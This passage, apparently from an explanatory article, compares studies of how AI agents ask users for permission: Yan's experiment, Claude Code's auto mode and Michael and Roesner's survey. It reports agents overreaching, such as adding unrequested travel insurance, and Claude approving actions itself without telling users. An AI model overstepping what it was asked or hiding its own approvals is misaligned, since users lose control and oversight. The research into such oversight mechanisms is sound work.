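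Automated review looks far better in Anthropic's test than in Yan's, mainly because Claude Code's auto mode blocks the actions it flags, while Yan's reviewing model could only allow an action or refer it to the user. Yan's model flagged all seven overreach actions, but users then approved 46% of the overreach. If the model had blocked what it flagged, it would have stopped all of the overreach.

It would also have stopped three of the 11 necessary actions, including the airport ride the user had asked for. Blocking works well for a coding agent because the agent can often reach the same goal more safely. But there may be no other way to book the ride, so asking the user makes more sense.

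People were also much better at refusing in Yan's experiment. Participants who were asked to approve every action refused 60% of the overreach, whereas Anthropic's testers refused 14% of the dangerous commands. Yan's participants saw only 18 prompts, each describing an action in plain language. Seven concerned overreach, so participants often had a reason to say no, while Anthropic's testers saw only one dangerous command in a session. Yan had also told participants to act as if they were supervising a new assistant.

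Finally, the overreach in Yan's experiment was mild. Some people would want $12 travel insurance, and 88% of those asked to approve each action let the assistant phone the airport to confirm the flight. Approving such actions isn't necessarily a mistake, so blocking more of them isn't always better for the user. Approving the commands in Anthropic's test is harder to justify.

Yan suggests showing users in advance how many prompts an "ask" rule will cause, and using their repeated answers to propose narrower rules. If a user keeps approving messages to the same recipient, the system could offer to allow those without asking and continue to ask about new recipients. For actions that are easy to undo, it could show a short countdown during which the user can cancel. Yan didn't test any of these ideas.

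### Losing control over permissions

In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) surveyed 21 proposed permission systems and tried out five commercial agents. They found that the commercial agents often made users choose between frequent prompts and an AI reviewer they could barely see or control.

Even with the Claude chatbot's "Needs approval" setting on, Claude sometimes approved an action itself, such as creating an email draft, without telling the user, so users might not have known that a model was deciding. They could prevent this only by blocking the tool completely. OpenAI's Codex was more open about automated review, which was off by default and had its own switch, but users couldn't turn it on for only some tools. Michael and Roesner tested the products in May and June 2026, so some of this may have changed.

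Claude Code's auto mode gives users more control because they can turn it off or add their own rules. A manager at the healthcare company Garner Health told Vorwerck that he had set it not to approve messages to other people. But Anthropic notes that when auto mode blocks something, the agent usually receives only a fixed phrase with no explanation, which makes it harder to learn what went wrong.

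Users can also keep some control by watching the agent and stepping in. Wu and colleagues cite usage data in which experienced Claude Code users turned on automatic approval more often than others but also interrupted the agent more often. But people's sense of control is a poor guide to how well a system protects them. Participants in all three of Yan's groups felt firmly in control, including those in the group that blocked the least overreach.

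Permissions can also be hard to take back. Only six of the 21 proposed systems clearly let users change or withdraw a permission later. Michael and Roesner found no way within Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for desktop work, to withdraw a session's access to a folder. Someone who grants access in a hurry may want to reconsider it after the deadline, so the product has to show which permissions are still in force and let the user cancel them.
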